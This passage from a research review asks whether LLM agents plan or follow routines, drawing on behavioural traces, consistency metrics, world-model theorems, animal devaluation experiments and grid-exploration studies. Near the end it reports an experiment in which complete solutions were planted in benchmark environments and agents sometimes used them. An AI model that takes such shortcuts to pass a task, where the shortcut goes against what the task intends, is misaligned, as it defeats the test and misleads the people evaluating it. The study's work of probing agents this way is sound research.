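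After the first few bug reports, even a thousand more traces of the same kind would measure the agent's consistency very precisely but provide almost no evidence about its cause. The stable pattern multiplies the odds of a plan by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If ten reports were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise the probability of a plan from 0.3 to about 0.58. But they aren't independent. Once the first few have shown that the agent is consistent, someone who believes in a routine expects the pattern on the next report just as confidently as someone who believes in a plan, so each further report multiplies the odds by a number close to 1.

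How strongly a purely behavioural test supports planning depends on how likely a model without a plan is to pass it. By Kuhn's theorem, some stepwise policy without a plan would do as well as the planner on any such test, so treating the test as strong evidence requires believing that training rarely produces that policy. The obvious reason to believe this is that the policy would be too complicated.

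### Goals, planning and simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an appeal to simplicity is harder to make than it looks. They were asking how a machine could work out what people want by watching them. They split a person into a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. "Planner" here means any such procedure, including a foolish one. A pair fits an observed policy π if

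p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help identify the reward function.

The coding agent's list-search-read-edit pattern would fit all of the following pairs:

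- The agent has no goal, and its planner simply outputs the four steps.
- The agent gets a reward for each step it in fact takes, and its planner looks only at the immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for each step it in fact takes, and its planner always picks the worst immediate option.
- The agent's goal is a repaired program, and its planner works out that reading the test will help.

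Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three kinds of pair degenerate. The first is a formal version of a routine, and the next two are limited to the current step. Only the last kind of pair involves looking ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler pairs does not rule out the degenerate ones. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Given any pair that fits, a short program can run it to get the policy and then build a degenerate pair from the policy, so the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. They argue less formally that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. They conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions about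 what counts as sensible behaviour, and can't have got those assumptions from observation alone.

One objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and there are degenerate pairs there too, such as empty initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. A defender of the argument can reply that physicists mainly want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting a policy. Splitting the policy into goals and planning is an extra step that the predictions need not depend on.

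The informal part of the argument also has a gap. A degenerate pair contains the whole policy, so it can't be much simpler than the shortest description of that policy. If that description consists of the agent's goal and a procedure that plans for it, then the reasonable pair is about as simple as the degenerate ones. Showing that the reasonable pair is complex doesn't rule this out, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a pair of similar complexity with the opposite goal. This is a serious problem for inferring goals but a smaller one for detecting planning, because both planners plan equally far ahead.

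If simpler explanations are preferable, consistency is a poor reason to infer planning. Four short rules can describe an agent that takes the same four steps on every bug report. But for an agent that finds sensible routes through thousands of very different repositories, a list of habits might be longer than a procedure that works out each route from the goal. Behaviour that adapts to circumstances is therefore better evidence of planning than behaviour that stays the same. This argument is only suggestive, because training doesn't necessarily find the shortest program.

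Action records leave a lot open even under more generous assumptions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximises a known quantity using an internal model of causes and effects, and that this model correctly predicts the results of the agent's decisions in familiar conditions. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two internal models that agree exactly about everything the system has seen.

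The two models make different predictions if every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure. One predicts that the first treatment then works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, while the other predicts 80% and 40%. Past behaviour can't show which model the system has, so it can't show which treatment the system would choose. Bellot and colleagues also derive when past behaviour does rule out a choice. It is more likely to do so if the new condition was already common in the old data.

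### What competence can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann treat both the agent's goals and its competence as unknown. A researcher can learn much more from behaviour when the researcher sets the goals and the agent is good at achieving them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

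By a world model they mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. Each one is the probability P of moving to a particular next state after a particular action in a particular state. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
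- The agent sees the full state of the environment and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent is competent at every goal made up of at most n sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice of sequences. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

It is then possible to calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

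|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To estimate a probability, the researcher gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways and records which it chooses. Suppose a repository has an unreliable test that passes at random 35% of the time. The agent can list the directory first and then see at most k passes in 20 runs of the test, or it can open the change log first and then see more than k passes. As k rises, the first way becomes more likely to succeed and the second less likely. The chance of at most six passes is 42% and the chance of at most seven is 60%, so the best possible agent switches from the change log to the directory at k = 7. Dividing 7 by 20 gives the 35% pass rate. A less competent agent may switch at a slightly different k, but the bound limits the resulting error. For a transition with P = 0.35, an agent that does at least half as well as the best possible agent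 on goals of up to 101 sub-goals gives an estimate within about 0.095.

The premise is demanding, but the result seems to hold under some violations of it. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theory guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered model. The model's average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

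Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *World Models in Pieces* that the premise is demanding. If an agent is suboptimal and chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, it can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on all goals as the goals get longer. This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum goal length and whose proof uses only n carefully chosen goals. But it suggests that real agents know only some parts of their environment. Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n when failures are rare. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent's choices fit a known probability but can't discover an unknown one.

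A coding agent violates several of the original assumptions because it sees only the files it has opened, usually samples its actions, and may be unable to restore a file it has deleted. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirements of full observation and deterministic choice, provided the failure rate is below one half. The goals must still refer to the true state of the environment, because an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

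Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem, where it holds, establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A world model represents what would happen after each possible action. An agent can have one without having chosen a course of action, just as someone can have an accurate map without having chosen a route.

In the either-or problems of Cifuentes's proof, one optimal policy picks its first action according to which outcome is more likely and then moves at random. Because there is no time limit, random movement eventually returns it to the test as often as needed. The transition probability can be recovered from that first choice, even though the policy plans none of its later steps. The theorem holds whether the first choice comes from predicting the two outcomes, which would be a small internal plan, or from a learned table that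 pairs each goal with an action.

The theorem also assumes competence across many goals, which is different from consistency. An agent that lists, searches, reads and edits on every bug report has shown what it does for one kind of goal. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals depend only on the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. To learn what a coding agent knows about a repository, a researcher would have to give it many different goals there, including some for which its usual first step is a mistake.

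## How consistent agents are in recorded runs

Studies of tens of thousands of recorded runs have found that agents tend to keep the order of their tool calls more stable than the details of those calls, and that different agents explore in recognisably different ways. Each of these patterns could be explained by something other than an internal plan, though the possible explanations differ from study to study.

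### Measuring how alike two runs are

Suppose the coding agent attempts the same bug report twice.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List `src` | List `src` |
| 2 | Search for "timeout" | Search for "retry" |
| 3 | Read `test_net.py` | Read `test_net.py` |
| 4 | Edit `net.py` | Read `settings.py` |
| 5 | | Edit `net.py` |

Tool-sequence similarity, the edit-distance score from the first section, compares only tool names. One insertion turns run A's sequence into run B's, and the longer run has five steps, so the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

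Argument similarity compares the arguments an agent passes to its tools in different runs. Yagubyan lines up the runs by step number and, at each step both runs reach, divides the number of arguments they share by the number of distinct arguments they use between them. Steps 1 and 3 score 1 here, and steps 2 and 4 score 0, for an average of 0.5. Both runs make the same edit at different steps, and comparing those edits with each other would raise the average to 0.75. A single extra step can make an agent's arguments look much less stable than they are.

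The two runs have four and five steps, so the coefficient of variation of their step counts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.5/4.5 ≈ 0.11. The share of unique sequences (the number of different tool sequences divided by the number of runs) is 2/2, or 100%. This is the least consistent score possible, even though the runs are nearly the same.

Two further measures describe the shape of a single run. Transition entropy, which Ma and colleagues use, captures how varied the moves are from one kind of action to the next. If pᵢ is the share of moves of type i, it equals

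−Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Run A has two moves from exploring to exploring and one from exploring to editing, so its transition entropy is about 0.92. Run B has three and one, so its entropy is about 0.81. Exploration front-loading is the share of a run's exploratory actions that fall in its first quarter. Run A's first quarter is one step, and that step is one of its three exploratory actions, so the score is 0.33. Exploration spread evenly over a run would score 0.25. Neither measure compares one run with another, so an agent that repeated the same twenty-step sequence every time would be perfectly consistent but could still have high transition entropy.

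Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, propose a measure that looks ahead from any point in a run. Two runs start from the same history s, and an automatic judge compares their actions aₜ and a′ₜ at each later step t. The disagreement d is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The divergence is the expected total

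U(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If the judge scored the first four steps above as 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, and γ were 0.9, this pair would contribute 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.18, counting only those steps. Abichandani and colleagues train a small network to predict U from the history, so that they can estimate it before a run ends.

A low U means that the agent strongly favours one next action. Actions that are not equivalent score at least 0.5, so two runs choose non-equivalent next actions with a probability of at most 2U, and equivalent ones with a probability of at least 1 − 2U. The probability of choosing equivalent actions is Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of each group of equivalent actions, and this sum can't exceed the largest pᵢ. The most likely group therefore also has a probability of at least 1 − 2U, which is 80% when U is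 0.1. The routine from the running example follows four fixed rules, so its U could be zero.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as sending an email or booking a meeting, which produced 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so the differences between runs came from the models. Similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Part of that gap may come from lining up the runs by step number, a problem that Yagubyan acknowledges.

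The agents were consistent across runs even though Yagubyan set the temperature to 1, so a low temperature doesn't explain the consistency. The harness's instructions were short and prescribed no order. The runs were also too short for the agents to imitate much of their own transcript, averaging 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones. The remaining possible explanations are an internal plan, a routine and the tasks themselves.

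The tasks could explain much of the consistency. Booking a design review takes a single tool call, and an agent has to look up Alice's address before it can email her. In another task, the user asks the agent to find an email, look up a contact and schedule a meeting, so the user has already supplied the order.

Four deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", are more informative. Tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 on these and 0.89 on the rest. It fell to 0.54 for Llama 3.3 70B but stayed above 0.80 for the proprietary models, which evidently had preferred sequences even when the user didn't spell out the steps. Yagubyan attributes this to training, which may reinforce the choice of procedure more reliably than the choice of tool arguments. But the study didn't vary the training, and a model that made the same plan each time would produce the same result.

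Of the pairs of runs that differed, 60% first diverged in the first two steps. But the runs were so short that two steps made up most of each one, so this is only weak evidence that an early choice settles the rest of the run.

Yagubyan found that agents used an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences in ten runs, depending on the model. Mehta, Ramesh and Singla had reported a similar range, 2.0 to 4.2, in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), for agents that answered questions by searching. In both studies, agents failed more often when they behaved less consistently. In Yagubyan's data, combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 succeeded 90% of the time, and the others 61%. Consistency may not have caused the success, since a task with only one sensible order of tool calls would tend to produce both.

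Training can also raise consistency. Abichandani and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5, with their measure as the reward. The divergence between repeated runs fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox, a set of tool-use tasks, but hardly changed on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service (from 0.873 to 0.875). The harness and tasks stayed the same, so training must have caused the improvement on ToolSandbox. The reward depended only on whether runs agreed, so the model could have earned it by following either a routine or a plan.

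The same training sometimes made agents fail more consistently. On one τ²-bench task, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 while its standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354. Abichandani and colleagues tested at temperature zero, but runs still differed. Tools and simulated users can reply differently even at that setting.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, with a memory tool, a way to message a human operator and permission to do what it wanted. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: building projects, running experiments on themselves, and philosophising about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in every run. If the patterns of all 18 runs had been random, in the same overall proportions, there would have been only about a 3%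 chance that at least three of the six models kept to one pattern in all three runs.

The agents had no assigned task, so the layout of a task can't explain why they behaved consistently across runs. Most of the other explanations remain possible. The harness used a "reflection and plan" template to carry each cycle's output into the next, so the agents worked from written plans and their own earlier text. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' design. Low temperature, between 0 and 0.2 for all six models, may also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and showed a different pattern in each of its three runs. The patterns are also very broad. For example, of the three GPT-5 runs that built projects, one refined a series of artefacts and another built a system for managing personal knowledge.

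### Patterns across many tasks

Across-instance consistency matters more for the claim that agents explore the same way from one task to the next. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, looked for it in 4,000 coding traces. They ran two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on the same 500 bug reports. They turned each trace into a graph, called a Graphectory, and labelled its actions by phase (locating the bug, patching it or validating the patch). They then searched for the longest sequences of phases that recurred in at least 30% of the runs in a group.

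Many of the patterns were cycles of locating, patching and validating. When SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 fixed an easy or medium bug, the shared pattern was one pass through the three phases. With Claude Sonnet 4 on medium bugs, the pattern was at least six locating actions, a patch, a validation, then more locating and validating. When SWE-agent with the small coding model Devstral failed on a hard bug, the pattern was locating followed by four rounds of patching and validating.

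Some of this order comes from how Liu and colleagues label actions. They label a test run as locating if it comes before the first patch and as validating if it comes after. An agent that ran a test, edited the code and ran the same test again would therefore get the full locate-patch-validate sequence. The 30% threshold is also generous, since a "shared" pattern could be absent from 70% of the runs.

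The harness is a strong candidate for explaining the rest of the consistency. Both harnesses' instructions set out much the same order of steps. OpenHands's instructions are more detailed, and with the same model its agents generally spent longer locating the bug. Each combination of model and harness ran only once per bug report, so the pattern recurred across different bugs, which low randomness alone can't explain. An internal plan, a routine, the environment and the agent's transcript all remain possible explanations.

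One comparison gives weak evidence that Devstral follows a routine. Its developers trained it inside OpenHands. The pattern shared by its successful runs on easy bugs began with at least eight actions to locate the bug when it ran in OpenHands, but only two when it ran in SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3 had the same short pattern in both. Liu and colleagues suspect that Devstral's training encouraged the extra searching, but Devstral may simply respond more strongly to OpenHands's instructions.

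An agent that followed the rule "if the test fails, patch again" would go through more cycles on harder bugs without representing any of those cycles in advance, so the longer cycles on harder bugs are not enough to show planning that adapts to difficulty. Agents can also succeed by different routes. Devstral and DeepSeek-V3, both in SWE-agent, fixed one bug in the web framework Django with almost the same patch, but Devstral took 15 steps and ran a test on its fix, while DeepSeek-V3 took nine steps and ran no test.

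Ma and colleagues compared a much wider range of agents. They described 126 combinations of model and harness by 16 features of their behaviour, such as how soon the agent began editing and how often errors followed one another. They then used an algorithm to group similar combinations into five types.

| Type | Combinations | Median steps | Transition entropy | Front-loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
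| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| Iterative, moderate | 21 | 37 | 1.16 | 0.42 |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Compact, front-loaded | 25 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The compact, front-loaded agents did almost all of their exploration in the first three or four steps. The long, exploratory ones did less at the start than they would have if they had spread their exploration evenly. Ma and colleagues kept five groups because the extra distinction was useful to developers, although a standard measure of how well the groups separate gave a better score for four.

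Runs of the harness mini-swe-agent fell into several types. With weak models they were short and resembled the compact, linear type, while with strong models they could exceed 40 steps. The harness therefore doesn't fix the pattern by itself, but it still has a large effect. When Ma and colleagues held the model fixed, the harness typically explained 78% of the variation in the mix of actions for Claude 4 Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (calculated from the rank order of the values). They also report that the harness explains 64% of the variation in how strongly the length of a run predicts success, and the model family 10%.

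These profiles are weaker evidence of across-instance consistency than they appear, because each one averages over hundreds of bug reports. An agent that always took 40 steps could have the same median number of steps as one that took anywhere from 10 to 70. The types show that agents differ on average, and every explanation except low randomness could easily account for that.

Zhuo and Liu held the harness fixed and changed the model. Their code-reading agent, Ada, produced 384 traces, one for each combination of four models, six repositories, four kinds of question and four versions of the prompt. Another 24 came from runs in which an automated coach could intervene. Two tools, one that outlines a file and one that reads a range of lines, accounted for 80.1% of calls in the main set. This concentration is not very surprising, because Ada had only three tools for looking at code.

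Pairs of successive calls distinguished the models better. GPT-4o tended to read neighbouring stretches of code, while Qwen3.5 skimmed across files more. These habits barely changed when the prompt told the agent to rely on evidence from the code rather than on prior familiarity. A prompt that imposed a 12-turn budget changed each model's habits differently. The shared harness can't explain the differences between models, but a model's training, its planning and its tendency to copy its own transcript all could. Each combination ran only once, so the main set measures consistency across instances and can't show how much repeated runs vary.

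Zhuo and Liu define the agent's "mindset", a term in their title, as a profile of observable choices and make no claim about hidden intent. They warn that reading a motive into every move "imputes intention to every trace and therefore explains nothing", but they also think that counting tool calls without interpreting them misses the behaviour. They therefore describe patterns such as skimming and close reading, and tie each description to the calls that support it.

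That warning helps interpret a pattern that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, found in a grid game. The agent sees only the squares around it and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It can spend energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden squares nearby. On 50 random maps at each of three sizes, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash concentrated these sensing actions in the first few steps, then mostly moved.

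This pattern of early sensing across games could come from a plan to survey the map and then act, or from a simpler rule of revealing hidden squares if there are any nearby and otherwise moving. The environment favours early sensing whether or not the agent represents its later route, because information is most useful when the agent has the least of it. The prompt may also encourage early sensing, since it lists the sensing actions and stresses acting robustly under uncertainty. The published profiles are averages over games, so they don't show how many individual games followed the pattern.

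The fifth model, Qwen3, seldom sensed and spent many of its early steps interacting with objects. It won one game out of 150, while the others won between 22% and 50% at each map size. But Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran Qwen3 without its reasoning mode and left reasoning on for the other models that supported it. Private reasoning, which could include a written plan, may explain some of the difference. More sensing didn't reliably bring more wins. GPT-5 mini did the most early sensing but had the lowest success rate of the four stronger models on the two smaller map sizes.

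In a side experiment, GPT-5 mini did better when the game moved it to another square less often, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took to reflect a "more plan-committed policy". Each setting had only five games. More games alone would not show that the agent had a plan, because an agent that relied on familiar surroundings to trigger its habits would also do worse after a sudden move.

### People and models in the same game

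*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose a potion, picked ingredients in order and learned whether the recipe was right. A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes. Many people worked through them in the order of the ingredients on the screen: first and second, first and third, first and fourth, then second and third. People did this 13.36 times on average (standard deviation 12.22). None of the models, with 50 runs each, showed a similar pattern.

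This doesn't show that people were planning and models weren't. As Molinaro and colleagues point out, someone who tests recipes in a fixed order has to remember only the last recipe and the rule for finding the next. By the definitions used here, that is a routine, although the person may have adopted it as part of a plan. Models had less need for this routine because their prompts contained every earlier attempt. Shortening that history to approximate the limits of human memory didn't make the models test in order. The measure also recognizes only one order, so a model that worked through the list backwards would not count as systematic.

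Runs of the same model were also consistent with each other, while people differed widely. Several models kept returning to a potion they had already solved. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B were right more often than people during the game, but their accuracy fell on a surprise test of all the potions because they had explored so little.

Each model ran each of ten arrangements of potions and ingredients about five times, so the similarity reflects consistency both between repeated runs of the same arrangement and between different arrangements. The main experiment used a temperature of 1, so a low temperature doesn't explain the similarity there. List order partly explains it, since three of the models favoured the first potion listed. The growing transcript may have encouraged repeated choices, and training could have instilled a habit of sticking with what works. The similarity would also be consistent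 with a plan to collect easy successes.

### Cues and reasons that occur together

In ordinary coding runs, the cue for a step and the reason for taking it usually appear together. For example, finding a relevant test file in a search gives a planning agent a reason to read it and also cues an agent that follows a routine to do so.

Researchers could look for exceptions in existing traces, such as runs on bug reports that name the faulty line. But those reports may also involve easier bugs or describe the fix, and either could change what the agent does. With a single run per report, it is hard to tell whether the agent took a different route because of the report or because the model happened to sample a different first action. Researchers can avoid these problems by running the same task many times, with and without the faulty line named in the report, and keeping everything else the same.

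## Experiments that change the task, the clues or the instructions

An experimenter can separate the cue for a step from the reason for taking it by removing the reason and leaving the cue. The experimenter also chooses which runs get the change, so the result can't be explained by some runs having an easier bug or, with enough runs, by a chance first action.

### Outcome devaluation

A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press it to get the food or just because the lever is there. *Place vs. Response Learning* recounts how Adams and Dickinson began to separate these possibilities in the 1980s with a method called outcome devaluation. After the rat has learned to press the lever, researchers make the food unattractive, most often by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. They class the pressing as goal-directed if the rat then stops, and as a habit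 if it continues.

The lever still looks the same, and only the value of the outcome of pressing it has changed. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, animals apparently perform goal-directed actions with a representation of the goal in memory. By the definitions used here, that is a very short internal plan, because a representation of a future outcome helps cause the present action.

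Researchers run the devaluation test without delivering any food, because even a habitual rat would stop pressing if each press brought food it now disliked. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, one group of rats kept pressing at the usual rate while the lever produced nothing, then pressed less once it delivered the devalued food again. During the test without food, they visited the food tray less often, which shows that the devaluation had worked even though their pressing hadn't changed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that without a check like this, a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

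Repetition alone doesn't reliably produce a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to make people's behaviour more habitual through long practice. So a long record of identical behaviour is weak evidence for either a routine or a plan.

An experimenter could run the equivalent test on the coding agent by waiting until its search has found a test file, then adding a message that the project's tests are out of date and check for the wrong results. The cue for reading the file is still there, but an agent that wanted to learn the correct behaviour from it no longer has a reason to open it. In control runs, the message would instead be that the project's images are out of date. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a similar control, in which mice were first fed either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. The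 experimenter would record the agent's next action before the harness returned anything, and would ask a separate copy of the agent whether the tests were reliable, to check that it had understood the message.

The rat learned to press the lever before it learned that the food makes it ill, so it has to combine the two. But a language model may have been trained on thousands of warnings about outdated tests, along with what programmers did next, so the message could itself be a cue for a different routine. Research on people and animals has a similar problem. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that strategies with no model of a task can "masquerade" as strategies that have one.

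A stricter version would split the information between two places. The bug report could say that the project now uses version 3 of a file format, while a note in the directory listing says that the tests cover version 2. Neither fact alone is a reason to skip the tests. The more facts an agent has to combine, the less likely it is to have learned a ready-made response in training.

### Grid maps without familiar cues

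Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, removed familiar cues from the environment instead. Their agents move one cell at a time over a grid map and see only their position, the directions open to them and the contents of the current cell. Some cells contain tasks with random names such as D7UX. When an agent finds a task, it learns the names of the task's direct prerequisites and of the tasks that directly follow it, but not their locations. Some tasks require all of their prerequisites and others any one of them. An agent that reaches a task before meeting this requirement has to come back later. An agent succeeds if it completes the goal task within a budget of three moves for every open cell on the map.

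Park and colleagues count only moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, so that they can judge exploration from actions alone without assuming a particular strategy. At each step they work out which destinations are worthwhile. A task is ready if the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites. Exploitation means acting on what the agent already knows.

| Situation | Worthwhile destinations | Type of error |
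|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Cells the agent could enter but hasn't | Exploration |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, with no new cells left | The ready tasks | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready, with new cells left | Both kinds | Counts as both |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any worthwhile destination. With several destinations this rule is too lenient, because an agent pacing back and forth between two of them is always getting closer to one. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score, covering the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

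S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of loops in the agent's path, e is the number of times it has crossed a link between cells, not counting the first two crossings of each link, and n is the same count for visits to each cell. If there are several destinations, a move that raises S is also an error. For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor it has already explored, and steps up, back, down and back again. The last step is its third visit to the middle cell, so n rises from 0 to 1 and the step is an error.

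This measures competence, and a routine can score perfectly on part of it. On a map without loops, an agent would make no exploration errors if it followed the rule "enter a neighbouring cell you haven't visited, or if there is none, go back the way you came", and it would never need to represent anything beyond its next step.

An agent must find a task before it can complete it, and across 13 models, agents with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often (R² = 0.947, on a logarithmic scale of errors). Exploitation errors were almost unrelated to success (R² = 0.006).

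Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time. They explored about equally in the first half of episodes, but Gemini explored more in the second half. In one example, Opus went back through cells it already knew when a route through new cells would have been just as short. Both models had the same kinds of maps, the same instructions and the same temperature, so these can't explain the difference. Gemini might have been gathering information for later tasks, or it might have had a habit of entering new cells. An experiment could test this by offering Gemini two equally short routes once the goal is ready, one through known cells and one through new cells. An agent that explored only to prepare for later tasks would then have no reason to prefer the new cells.

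Park and colleagues also changed the instructions. With GPT-4.1, a short instruction to prioritise exploration produced the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate, while one to prioritise exploitation produced the fewest exploitation errors. The model's usual balance between the two is therefore easy to shift, but this doesn't show what produces that balance when no such instruction is given.

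At every turn, a memory harness gave the agent a summary of the cells it had visited, the cells it could still enter and the tasks that were ready, all of which the agent could have worked out from its own history. With the harness, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its successful runs took 66 moves on average instead of 93. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 52% to 89%. Many of the earlier failures evidently came from losing track of the map, so they weren't good evidence that the agents lacked a plan.

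Park and colleagues also replaced the random names in the tasks with steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, but its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015. Meaningful names could help an agent anticipate later steps, or they could lead it to follow a familiar cooking order. The comparison used only four maps, with five runs per map for each version of the prompt.

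Park and colleagues caution that the same agent can take substantially different paths in different runs, even at temperature 0. A different path puts the agent in different situations, which changes its error rates. They ran three seeds for each of nine kinds of map and expect clearer trends with more runs.

### Planted solutions

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, kept the tasks familiar but planted a complete solution in each environment. The solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and the bug reports of SWE-Bench Verified. In AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars, it was an extra command described in its documentation as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted an agent as using the solution if it issued a command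 that referred to it, such as one to read or run the file.

| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models, and the percentages are shares of all runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 46% of the solutions it found and the other two models used about 63%, so "ignore" is too strong a word there, though it fits the other two benchmarks.

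The agents could use the solutions. When the task instructions told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so in 95% of Terminal-Bench runs. Changing the temperature or the file's name made almost no difference, even when the file was called `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`.

The agents probably did not avoid the solutions on purpose. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read what agents wrote after finding a solution they didn't use. It found no case in which an agent wrote that it suspected a trap, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. gpt-oss-120b also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at the low reasoning setting and 37% at the high one. Training against copying answers could still make agents reluctant to use the solutions without their mentioning it in the text.

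Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents are "open-loop sequence generators", which use the environment to fetch information they expect but don't revise their strategy. That description applies equally to an agent that follows a fixed plan and one that follows a routine.

The best evidence that agents follow a routine is the effect of their tools. In all four comparisons, agents used a smaller share of the solutions they found when they had a dedicated file editor as well as the command line. This was true even of a model that had never encountered the editor in the researchers' fine-tuning. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing. But if agents had a simple habit of opening files with familiar names, calling the solution `README.md` should have helped, and on Terminal-Bench it made almost no difference (37.5% of runs against 37.1%).

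Inattention explains other results. In nearly all SWE-Bench Verified runs where an agent found the solution but didn't use it, the agent's reasoning never mentioned it. When gpt-oss-120b found the solution file on Terminal-Bench, asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised use of the solution from 37% to 53%, though the question may also have hinted that something was. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that current agents vary how they sample from a fixed distribution instead of updating a predictive model as they interact. An agent that doesn't predict what a directory should contain would have no expectations that a strange file could contradict.

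The support for a fixed plan is weaker. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, then wrote that it needed to find the contacts it had to message. It could have been following a plan it had already formed, or choosing each step from the user's request. To distinguish a fixed plan from inattention, researchers could reveal the same solution either before the agent has started on an approach or several steps later, with the same amount of text before it in both cases. If the agent rarely revises its plan, the later solution should help it less, whereas inattention should affect both cases equally.

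The results are evidence against one kind of planning, in which an agent reconsiders its options at every step by predicting their consequences. Such an agent should nearly always run a file that solves the task, unless it has a reason not to.

### Games with a secret item

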